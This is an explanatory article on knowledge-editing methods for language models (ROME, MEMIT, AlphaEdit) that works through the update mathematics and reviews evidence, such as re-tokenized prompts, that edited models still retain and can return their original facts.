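# Original facts that remain recoverable in edited language models

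## How a model recalls a fact and how an edit changes it

Knowledge editing is a family of methods for changing a language model's answer to one factual question without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model learns many facts in training, some of them wrong or out of date, and retraining it to correct just one is far too expensive. An editing method instead makes a small change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. After most edits, the model gives the new answer on standard tests, even when the question is reworded. Since 2023, however, several groups of researchers have recovered the old answer from edited models, which raises the question of whether an edit replaces the original fact or only adds a new answer that the model usually gives instead.

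Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the standard example, the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is located in the city of", and the object is Paris. If an editor wants the model to answer "Rome" instead, Paris is the original answer, o, and Rome is the new answer, o*. The new answer here is deliberately false. The model cannot have learned from its training text that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so if it now gives that answer, the edit is the cause.

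### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, the two open models on which most of the early work took place. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each part adds its output to the vector at each position:

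hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the vector at one token position after layer l, aˡ is the attention output, and mˡ is the MLP output. The running sum is called the residual stream. Components only add to this stream, so one can cancel an earlier component's output only by adding an opposing vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

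Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then uses those weights to copy over a transformed version of the information there. Because heads can't use later positions, the model has no access to the words "is located in" at the token "Tower".

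An MLP layer works on one position at a time and has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a key. The second turns the key into a value, which goes into the residual stream. Many researchers treat this second matrix as a memory: the key for the Eiffel Tower selects an association, and the value that comes back carries properties of the tower. (Attention layers have "keys" and "values" of their own, which have nothing to do with these.)

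### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens reads a vector from the middle of the model by applying the model's final conversion into vocabulary scores, skipping the remaining layers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied it at layer 40 of GPT-2 to the last token of "Iron Man" and found "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark" among the top-scoring tokens. The reading is approximate, especially in the early layers, where vectors are still far from their final form.

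Activation patching runs the model twice and copies an internal vector from one run into the other. If this also transfers the answer, the vector was on the path by which the model recalled the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version they named causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored vectors from the noise-free run one at a time. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

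Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then measures how the model's predictions change. If the probability of "Paris" drops when one attention head's output is set to zero, that head was helping to produce "Paris". Attention knockout is a narrower form that only blocks one token position from attending to another.

### Three steps of recall

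Geva and colleagues combined these tools to trace how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. They describe recall as a three-step process.

Recall begins with subject enrichment, in which the early and middle layers add information related to the subject to the vector at its last token. The researchers measured this by taking the top 50 tokens under the logit lens and calculating the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far higher than at other positions. Zeroing the early MLP outputs at that token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the enrichment comes from the MLP layers. The model has not yet reached the relation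 at this point, so the vector for "Tower" has to hold information for any question that might follow, whether about the tower's city, builder or height.

The relation then reaches the final token of the prompt. Blocking the final position from reading the non-subject words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking it from reading the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers, so the subject information arrives after the relation.

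The last step is extraction, in which attention heads in the upper layers, working at the final token, pull one attribute out of the enriched subject vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token under the logit lens, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The right attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject vector, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, but ranked first in the attention output, so the heads do select it.

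Geva and colleagues examined the weights of the attention heads, without running a prompt, to test whether a head alone can map a subject's tokens to the answer. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that did, with the answer among its ten strongest outputs for a subject token. About 150 heads in GPT-2 held such mappings, and some held hundreds each. Extraction heads may therefore store part of a fact as well as carry what the MLP layers supply, which matters for what an edit can leave behind.

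It is less clear how far this account applies beyond the two GPT models. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced "The official language of France is" through GPT-2 Medium and found a head that reads the position of "France" and outputs the answer. But the correct answer emerged gradually through the early and middle layers instead of being extracted abruptly in a late one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares architectures and reports a larger departure. In models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, factual associations are stored more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers. If that finding holds, an edit confined to MLP layers would change even less of the stored fact in those models than in GPT-2.

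### How ROME and MEMIT write a new association

The best-known editing methods use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the layers where the model seems to store a fact and then changes the weights there. Meng and colleagues based the first of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on their causal tracing results. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had recovered up to 6.6 points of probability, while restoring attention outputs had recovered only up to 1.6. They therefore chose the MLP layer at the centre of the effect, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, as the storage site. When they tested edits at other layers and tokens, the middle layers at the subject's last token worked best.

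ROME changes one matrix, the second matrix of that layer's MLP. To send the Eiffel Tower to Rome it goes through these steps:

1. It computes a key for the subject. The model reads a set of short random texts that all end in "Eiffel Tower", and ROME averages the keys that arise at the last token, so that the edit does not depend on one particular context.
2. It searches for a value. By gradient descent (repeated small adjustments in whichever direction helps) it finds a vector that, put in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes the model continue the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
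3. It changes the matrix so that the key returns exactly the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to the other keys that the matrix serves. ROME estimates what those other keys look like from 100,000 samples taken from Wikipedia text.

The procedure takes about two seconds on one graphics card. The search in the second step rewards a high probability for "Rome" and has no term for "Paris". The probability of "Paris" on the edit prompt falls because probabilities must add up to one, but the objective doesn't require the vector to be free of information about Paris.

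ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands at once with MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT first finds a residual-stream vector for the subject's last token at the highest of these layers that would make the model give the new answer. It then updates the layers from lowest to highest, so that each supplies a roughly equal share of the change needed to reach that vector, and recomputes the model's internal vectors after each update. ROME requires the key to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds a least-squares fit to the new and old associations together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives, which both aim to add new associations while keeping old ones.

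Both methods intervene in the enrichment step. They alter what the MLP layers write at the subject's last token and leave the weights of every attention head unchanged. The heads that used to extract "Paris" therefore keep whatever subject-to-answer mappings they contain, but they now receive a different vector. Yao and colleagues observed this in one case. Before a ROME edit whose new answer was "Intel", one head took the subject word "controller" as input and output "controller"; after the edit, it output "Intel". They concluded that edits "may not alter the storage but merely add signals" to the model's circuits. Their evidence was thin, a few worked cases in small models, but the later experiments test this hypothesis.

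One practical reason to leave attention weights alone is that editing them can fail to change answers to other questions about the subject. Meng and colleagues tried the Rome edit by fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, in the region where attention matters most. The model learned to complete the edit prompt with "Rome", but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it still described a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model called the tower the symbol of Rome, because changing the subject's vector affects the answers to many questions about the subject.

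An edit can also change facts it was not meant to change. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a ROME edit that changes the German footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, after which the model also gives answers associated with Britain about his wife and his other relationships. They attribute this to editing at the subject's last token, where the model has not yet read the relation, so the change cannot apply to citizenship alone.

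Successfully editing a fact at a chosen layer does not prove that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, which found that a fact can be changed by editing layers other than the ones where tracing locates it. An edit can therefore write the new answer ("Rome") in one place while the original ("Paris") remains in several others.

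### Later variants

Three descendants of these methods come up repeatedly in the evidence on recovery.

r-ROME is a repair. Some ROME edits had a way of wrecking the model outright, so that it repeated a single word without end. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in the published code, which used the averaged key in some places of the update and the key from the bare prompt in others. With the averaged key throughout, the collapses stopped. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the share of edits that held was 97.9%, against 62.4% with the original code. Odd behaviour after a ROME edit may therefore come from this fault and have little to do with how models store facts.

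PMET refines MEMIT's search for the value. MEMIT optimises the whole residual-stream vector, which mixes the contributions of attention and the MLP. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) optimise separate adjustments to the attention and MLP outputs at the same time, but write only the MLP adjustment into the weights. They justify this with an analysis of GPT-J, in which the MLP's effect on the vectors stabilised after about layer 15 while attention's kept changing. They infer that attention stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, along with a small amount of factual knowledge, and needs no update. The analysis measures how similar vectors are, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The conclusion is also in tension with the subject-to-answer mappings that Geva and colleagues found in the attention heads' weights.

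*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects other facts from the edit. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a number for its strength. The change that ROME makes to its matrix is a single such piece, which is what "rank-one" means. AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, decomposes a matrix built from them, and keeps only the directions in which those keys have almost no strength. It then restricts the edit to these directions, known as the null space, so that the edited matrix returns practically the same values as before for the protected keys.

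*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main editing scores on the original models. It also found that AlphaEdit's advantage carries over unevenly to newer model families, and that performance starts to decline after about 5,000 successive edits. AlphaEdit's protection is for facts that the editor did not mean to change, and it does not affect what remains of the original fact after an edit.

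### CounterFact and the standard scores

Most of these results rest on CounterFact, a dataset compiled by Meng and colleagues. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false one to replace it. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes a prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as the airline AnadoluJet, also headquartered in Ankara. The false answers have low probability before the edit, which makes the test harder than earlier ones, where the requested answer was often plausible from the start.

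Three scores recur in nearly every study:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one on the edit prompt: P(o*) > P(o).
- Generalisation is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Locality, also called specificity, is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the original answer still beats the new one. The Louvre should stay in Paris.

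Some studies also measure fluency and consistency in longer passages. Others use zsRE, a question-answering dataset on which an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most likely output.

The figures below come from the ROME and MEMIT papers and from Fang and colleagues. Their settings differ too much to rank the methods, but each edited model can be compared with its unedited version.

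| Model and edit (CounterFact) | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one edit at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

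Efficacy records only which of two answers the edited model gives a higher probability, so some of the old fact may remain even when the score is 100%. A model that gives "Rome" a probability of 31% and "Paris" 30% passes, as does one that gives them 99% and zero. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 on the paraphrases. A smaller gap could mean that the original answer has regained probability or that probability has shifted from the new answer to other words, and the average does not distinguish the two cases.

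The choice of prompts narrows the test further. The paraphrases come from templates that all name the subject, so they all lead the model to the key that the edit has changed. Locality tests for the original answer only with other subjects. It measures whether the model still places the Louvre in Paris, not whether the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris survives somewhere in the weights. All three scores also use only the model's final output, and none involves applying the logit lens to a middle layer, removing a head or examining the edited matrix. An edit that erased the link to Paris could therefore score the same as one that only outweighed it.

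## What the mathematics of an edit replaces and what it leaves

ROME adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices, so anyone can calculate what the edited layer will return for any input. The calculation shows that the edit sets the layer's output for a single key. The edit does not determine what happens to the original answer at other keys, and only partly determines it at that one.

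### The update formula

Meng and colleagues take W, the second matrix of the MLP layer, to be the one that maps a set of keys K to a set of values V with the smallest total squared error. Requiring the subject's key k* to return the new value v* exactly turns W into:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Wk* is the layer's output for the subject before the edit, so v* − Wk* is the change the editor wants at that key. C is KKᵀ, a table of how strongly each direction occurs among the keys and which directions occur together. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives little weight to directions that many keys share and more weight to unusual ones. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ gives a full matrix. The denominator of Λ is a single number that scales the update so that the edited layer returns exactly v* for k*.

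If W is the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Requiring W'k* = v* changes this to W'C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the old values V and leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. An editor can therefore compute the update without finding out what the matrix stores or identifying the part of a value that stands for Paris.

The old pairs in K and V also include whatever the matrix stored about the Eiffel Tower, and the least-squares fit tends to preserve them except where they conflict with the new value at k*.

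To find the edit write for some other key k, multiply the update by k:

edit write at k = (v* − Wk*) × s(k), where s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The first factor is a fixed vector, so the edit adds the same vector to the output for every key, scaled by s(k). This scale is 1 at k* and falls as a key becomes less similar to k*, as measured by C⁻¹. It can reach zero or turn negative. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, and those with s(k) = 0 form a 6,399-dimensional subspace on which W' gives the same output as W.

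A key can also differ greatly from k* and still receive the edit write at full strength, if the difference lies in directions that C⁻¹ treats as unrelated to k*. The layer then adds whatever W already stored for that difference. The original answer can therefore return at the edited layer either because the edit write weakens or because the rest of the key adds support for the old answer that the edit left unchanged.

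The model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Tower" depends only on the subject and the text before it. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower, which millions of people visit each year, stands in" therefore produce the same key, and the edit writes the same value for both. If rewording after the subject brings Paris back, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in what later attention heads pick up from the added words. Text before the subject, however, changes the key, and a prompt that describes the tower without naming it never produces the edited key.

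Results from Gupta and colleagues fit this picture. They tested r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, and p-ROME, which uses only the key from the bare prompt. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 99.0% for r-ROME and 99.7% for p-ROME, but on paraphrases r-ROME scored 95.8% and p-ROME only 88.7%. The paraphrase gap was smaller in GPT-J, where r-ROME scored 99.1% and p-ROME 97.0%. CounterFact's paraphrases put an unrelated sentence before the subject, which moves the key away from the bare one, so an edit centred on the bare key would apply more weakly.

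The formula also suggests why mixing the two keys, as the original ROME code did, could wreck a model. Mixing them made the denominator a product of two different keys. This product is always positive when the keys are the same, but it can fall close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous. Gupta and colleagues found that using one key consistently made the updates orders of magnitude smaller.

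### A worked example

A matrix with four numbers is enough to show what can happen to the old answer. Suppose that a value has two entries, the support for the old answer and the support for the new one, and that the larger entry wins. A key also has two entries. One is on when the subject appears as it does in the edit prompt, and the other is a feature that other contexts add. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula, and let

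W = [[3, 2], [0, 0]] and k* = (1, 0)

The top row of W determines the support for the old answer, and the bottom row determines the support for the new one. Before the edit, k* returns (3, 0), so the old answer has more support.

An editor could choose v* = (0, 4), which removes the old support at k* and puts new support in its place. This replacing edit adds the difference, (0, 4) − (3, 0) = (−3, 4), to the left column, giving W' = [[0, 2], [4, 0]]. The editor could instead choose v* = (3, 5), which keeps the old support and adds a larger amount of new support. This adding edit gives W' = [[3, 2], [5, 0]]. Both edits give the new answer more support than the old one at k*, so both pass an efficacy test.

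| Key | Strength of edit write | Before the edit | Replacing edit | Adding edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 5) |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.3 | (2.9, 0) | (2, 1.2) | (2.9, 1.5) |
| (1, 3) | 1 | (9, 0) | (6, 4) | (9, 5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

At the key (0.3, 1), the edit write has 30% of its full strength. The replacing edit therefore subtracts only 0.9 from the old answer's support of 2.9 and adds 1.2 to the new answer's support, so the old answer wins by 2 to 1.2. At (1, 3), the edit write has its full strength, but the old answer still wins because the right-hand column of W contributes 6 to its support.

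The replacing edit is harder to undo than the adding edit. After the replacing edit, the old answer outscores the new one only when the key's second entry is more than twice its first, whereas after the adding edit the second entry only has to be larger than the first. But even the replacing edit leaves the right-hand column unchanged, which gives the matrix a second way to produce the old answer. It follows from the formula that ROME would leave such a column in place, but whether an actual MLP layer has one for a given fact has to be tested.

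### What the search for the new value keeps

The value of v*, which is found by optimisation, determines which of the two edits a real one resembles. ROME's published code starts from the layer's original output at the subject's last token and learns a vector to add to it, with a penalty on large changes. Meng and colleagues define MEMIT's target in the same form, as z = h + δ, where h is the original residual-stream vector and δ is the learned change. Both searches therefore begin with the old support in place, as in the adding edit, and any of it that goes missing was removed because subtracting it helped the optimisation.

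The optimisation also favours subtracting some of the old answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. Gradient descent raises the score of "Rome" in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of "Paris" in proportion to the current probability of "Paris". In the sample of 1,000 known facts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of only 27%. At that probability, the upward push on the new answer starts out nearly four times as strong as the downward push on the old one. The downward push then shrinks as "Paris" becomes less likely. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the search adjusts a vector in the middle of the model, several layers before the final scores. They suggest that the edit both adds the new answer and replaces the old one, with more adding than replacing.

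Other settings also tend to limit how much of the original fact is removed. ROME stops its search after 20 steps, or earlier if the total loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer. After that, nothing rewards removing more of the old one. The loss term that keeps the continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" unchanged also favours keeping much of the original value, perhaps including the tower's link to France, which a description of the tower may well draw on.

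MEMIT limits the length of δ. On GPT-J, δ may be at most three-quarters as long as h, so the target keeps at least a quarter of h's length in its original direction. On the larger GPT-NeoX, the limit is three-tenths, which leaves at least seven-tenths. These limits prevent δ from replacing the whole vector, but they don't guarantee that the information about Paris survives, since it may take up a small part of h that δ could cancel completely.

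### How MEMIT spreads the change over layers

MEMIT applies the same kind of update at several layers. In GPT-J, layer 3 aims to supply a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what then remains, and so on up to layer 8, which aims for everything that is left. For a batch of new keys K₁, the update at each layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R holds the wanted changes and C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much the old associations count. For a single edit, this reduces to ROME's formula with one difference: the denominator is 1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k* where ROME has k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. Each layer therefore falls a little short of the change it aims for, even at k* itself. If C₀ is the identity matrix, as in the worked example, the shortfall is half, and the replacing edit returns (1.5, 2) at the edited key. The new answer still wins, but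 half of the old support is back.

In a real MEMIT edit, later layers make up part of the shortfall because the method recomputes the model's vectors after each update, but no later update corrects the shortfall at the last edited layer. Meng and colleagues found that a higher λ protects other facts better but lowers efficacy and generalisation, which is consistent with the formula. They also found that ROME generalises better than MEMIT when there are only a few edits, and suggest that ROME's exact fit is the likely reason.

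In a large batch, what the edit adds at any key is a weighted sum of the wanted changes for all the facts in the batch. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower can therefore receive small contributions from thousands of other edits, which could strengthen or weaken the old answer in ways that no single edit would.

### Overwriting, suppression and competition

The example distinguishes three possibilities that a single efficacy score does not. In overwriting, the old association is gone from the weights, so no input or pathway can retrieve it. In suppression, it remains, but the edit stops it from reaching the output. In competition, the old and new associations both contribute, and which one prevails depends on the prompt.

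The adding edit is a case of competition. The replacing edit overwrites the old support at k* but leaves it to compete at other keys, so one edit can affect parts of the same fact differently. Suppression requires a mechanism outside the matrix, and normalisation is one candidate. A transformer rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before most of its computations. If an edit turns (3, 0) into (3, 5), rescaling each vector to length one reduces the old support from 1 to about 0.51, although the edit subtracted nothing from it. An edit that writes a very large vector could therefore shrink the original signal to near zero in every later layer.

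Each account makes different predictions about experiments on an edited model:

| | New prompts | Removing attention heads | Removing part of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The old answer appears no more often than a guess would | May damage the new answer, but cannot bring back the old one | Restores the old answer only by putting back what the update had subtracted |
| Suppression | The old answer returns when the prompt avoids the block | Removing the heads that carry the block restores the old answer | Removing the part that blocks is enough, even if the rest stays |
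| Competition | The old answer gains by degrees as the prompt adds support for it or weakens the edit write | Removing a head helps whichever answer it was not carrying | The balance shifts by degrees, with a different tipping point for each fact |

In practice, suppression and competition are hard to tell apart because a strong competitor looks much like a block. The best way to distinguish them is to measure inside the model whether the old answer's signal stays constant while the output changes. Prompting can clearly distinguish either one from overwriting, provided the prompt doesn't hint at the old answer. A model that has lost the link to Paris might still guess "Paris" for a famous tower in a sentence about France.

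Removing part of the update is the weakest of the three tests, as the example shows. If an experimenter scales the whole update down, the old answer wins again at k* once the replacing edit falls below 43% of its strength, or the adding edit below 60%. The replacing edit had left no support for the old answer at k*, but its update contains the old value with a minus sign, so shrinking the update puts some of that value back. A better test removes only the support for the new answer, which leaves (0, 0) at k* for the replacing edit and (3, 0) for the adding edit.

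### Rebuilt weights, encoded facts and elicited answers

The flaw in that test points to a wider confusion about the word "recovery", which can mean that someone can rebuild the old weights, that the edited model still encodes the old fact, or that someone can make it give the old answer.

Anyone who kept a copy of the update can subtract it to restore W exactly. This doesn't show that the edited model retains the original information, because the saved copy supplies what is missing. Rebuilding the old weights is more informative when the method has only the edited weights. Even then, success may mean that the update has a recognisable form the method can find and cancel. In the example, the replacing edit removes the 3 in the top left corner of W, but someone who worked out the update could put it back.

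A fact is encoded in the edited model if the weights still hold the association, whether or not it affects any answer. The 2 in the right-hand column would be encoded even if no prompt produced a key that reached it. An experimenter can look for traces of an encoded fact by reading internal vectors, for example with the logit lens. A trace of Paris in a vector does not prove that the original fact is still encoded, because the word could be there for other reasons, such as the tower's association with France.

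The claim that an edited model can be made to give its old answer matters most in practice, because a user can do this without access to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) use the term "knowledge recovery" only when an intervention on the input restores the original answer without changing the edited weights. They distinguish this from edit reversal, which changes the weights to undo the edit. They also draw on a distinction between the facts a model encodes and the facts that ordinary prompting can reach.

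If a prompt that carries no information about the original answer makes the edited model produce that answer far more often than guessing would, the model must still encode the fact in some form. A model may also encode a fact that no known prompt brings out. Rebuilding the original weights with outside information proves neither that the edited model encodes the fact nor that a prompt can bring it out, because the old answer then comes from the rebuilt model.

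### Redundancy and the single edited site

The calculation so far covers one matrix, but a transformer has many layers that could hold parts of the same fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is also the best layer to edit. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each with ROME at nine different layers. Many facts traced most strongly to layers that ROME and MEMIT do not normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

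The main measure of an edit's success was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. It averaged 99% at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits to facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly less successful (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

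That last comparison calls for caution because nearly every edit succeeded at nearly every layer, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The failures at the last layer probably account for much of what the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. They also tried to erase facts by minimising the probability of the true answer without naming a new one. Tracing was of little use there too, never explaining more than an extra 3.2% of the variation across four variants of the task and four editing methods. The facts were all short English statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

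One proposed explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to, but an edit at one layer can override information the model accumulates at others. If so, an edit at layer 6 can succeed even for a fact stored mainly in layers 16 to 20.

Those later layers may still behave differently after the edit. Each computes its key from the residual stream, which now includes the edited layer's output, so an unchanged matrix can receive a changed key and return a changed value. Whether it still returns "Paris" depends on how much the key has changed. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ask how a change to one layer can override several intact routes to the old answer. They argue that the edit works by suppression, citing a single mask that reverses most edits when applied to the edited weights.

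Another kind of redundancy appears only when part of a model is disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied an unedited model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt and measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original top answer. In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

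The compensation was substantial but incomplete. It was also fairly local, since most other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, the random switching-off of components during training, which earlier work had suggested as the cause of such backup behaviour. They offer no firm explanation of their own.

The experiment by McGrath and colleagues does not establish that a model repairs an edited fact in the same way. They removed a signal, whereas an edit replaces it with a strong signal for another answer, so backup components that respond to a missing answer may not respond to an edit. The experiment also covered attention at the end of the prompt, while ROME and MEMIT write to MLP layers at the subject.

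The Hydra effect matters more for interpreting ablation experiments on edited models. If an experimenter removes a head and the answer stays the same, the head may still have been important, because another may have taken over. If removing a head brings "Paris" back, the answer may come from a backup route that contributed nothing while the head was working. That result would rule out overwriting, because the edited model could still reach the old fact, but it would not show that the old fact had been competing all along.

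A single-site edit leaves in the weights any part of the old association stored in another layer or in an attention head. These parts may not be enough to produce the old answer by themselves, they may not stay active once the edit has changed their input, and an ordinary prompt may not reach them.

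## Questions that return the old answer without naming it

If an edit leaves parts of the old association in the weights, an unusual question may get the old answer when an ordinary one does not. The fairest tests keep that answer out of the prompt, because a model can repeat any word it has just read. Prompts that contain it need extra controls.

To show that the old fact is still accessible, a study also has to count the old answers themselves, which several well-known tests don't do. A model that stops answering "Rome" may say "Milan", or something that isn't a city, instead of going back to "Paris".

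### The same text in different tokens

A tokeniser normally splits a given text in only one way. But its vocabulary includes short pieces, down to single letters, so many other token sequences can spell the same text. Anyone who runs an open model locally can input one of these sequences directly. Models train only on the standard sequences, but they often process the others correctly.

Splitting the subject into different tokens changes the key there, because the key reflects what the early layers have gathered from those tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied this process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by training simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from the vector at one position. At the last token of a CounterFact subject, the classifiers' accuracy on both that token and the preceding ones dropped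 within the first few layers, which did not happen at other kinds of token. They interpret this drop as a trace of the model merging the pieces of a name into one representation.

If someone splits "Tower" into "Tow" and "er", the model merges different pieces across a different number of positions. The result may be close enough for the model to recognise the Eiffel Tower, but it won't exactly match the vector behind k*. As in the worked example, a changed key can be enough for the model to return the old answer.

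Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested how often this happens. They used five open models with 8 or 13 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2. They applied six methods:

- MEMIT and AlphaEdit
- RECT and PRUNE, which limit how much an edit disturbs the weights
- CoME, which tries to remove the old knowledge before inserting the new
- LTU, an unlearning method, which aims to suppress an answer without teaching a new fact

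The researchers took facts from six datasets, including 1,000 each from CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, and kept only those the unedited model answered correctly. They split each prompt in 30 random ways and counted how often the original answer appeared in the model's continuation.

This is a direct count of returns, and the average was 38.6%. The rate ranged from 19.7% to 58.9% across combinations of model, method and dataset. Averaging the published rates by method gives 39.2% for MEMIT, 34.0% for AlphaEdit and 35.4% for CoME, so the attempt to remove the old knowledge first made little difference. For MEMIT on Llama 3, the replies break down as follows:

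| Dataset | Old answer (%) | New answer (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 50.3 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| MQuAKE | 46.9 | 15.6 | 37.5 |
| Real Authors | 43.8 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| RippleEdits | 37.5 | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| Known-1000 | 36.5 | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| World Facts | 27.0 | 48.0 | 25.0 |

In one example, AlphaEdit changed Llama 3's completion of "The novel 1984 was written by" from George Orwell to George R.R. Martin. The edited model named Martin when given the standard tokens, but it named Orwell when the researchers split "The" into single letters and "novel" into "n", "ove" and "l". Another split produced Michael Moorcock.

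Odd splits also make an unedited model less accurate, so the rates after an edit need to be compared with the rates before it. On the Real Authors facts, Llama 3 gave the original answer for 70.1% of the odd splits before the MEMIT edit and 43.8% afterward, a relative drop of about 38%.

A second experiment shows that the original answer is often the most common wrong reply. Baser and colleagues built an attack that needs neither the original answer nor the unedited model. It collects 50 splits, chosen to keep the vector at the subject's last token close to its usual value. It then discards every reply containing the new answer and takes the most common of the rest. This was the original answer for 60.9% of facts, and the original answer was among the five most common for 74.5%. With randomly chosen splits, these figures were 30.7% and 36.9%. The experiment covered only edits that had passed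 the usual efficacy test, so failed edits cannot explain the result.

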